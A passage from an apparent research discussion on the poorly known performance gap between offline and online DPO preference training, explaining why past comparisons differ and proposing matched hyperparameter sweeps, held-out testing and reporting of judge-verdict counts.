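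The size of the gap is poorly known. None of these comparisons shows how it changes as both sides receive larger evaluation budgets, and the comparisons also differ in amount of training data, judge and model. Those differences explain most of the spread from a 1.5-point lead for DPO to a 30-point lead for online DPO, so averaging the results would be misleading.

For a better estimate, researchers would need to run separate sweeps for offline and online training, using the same starting model and the same number of configurations. They would then need to run a final test on new prompts and plot the expected best score for each method. They would also need to report how many judged responses online training used, because two methods with equal tuning budgets can still differ by more than 100,000 verdicts.
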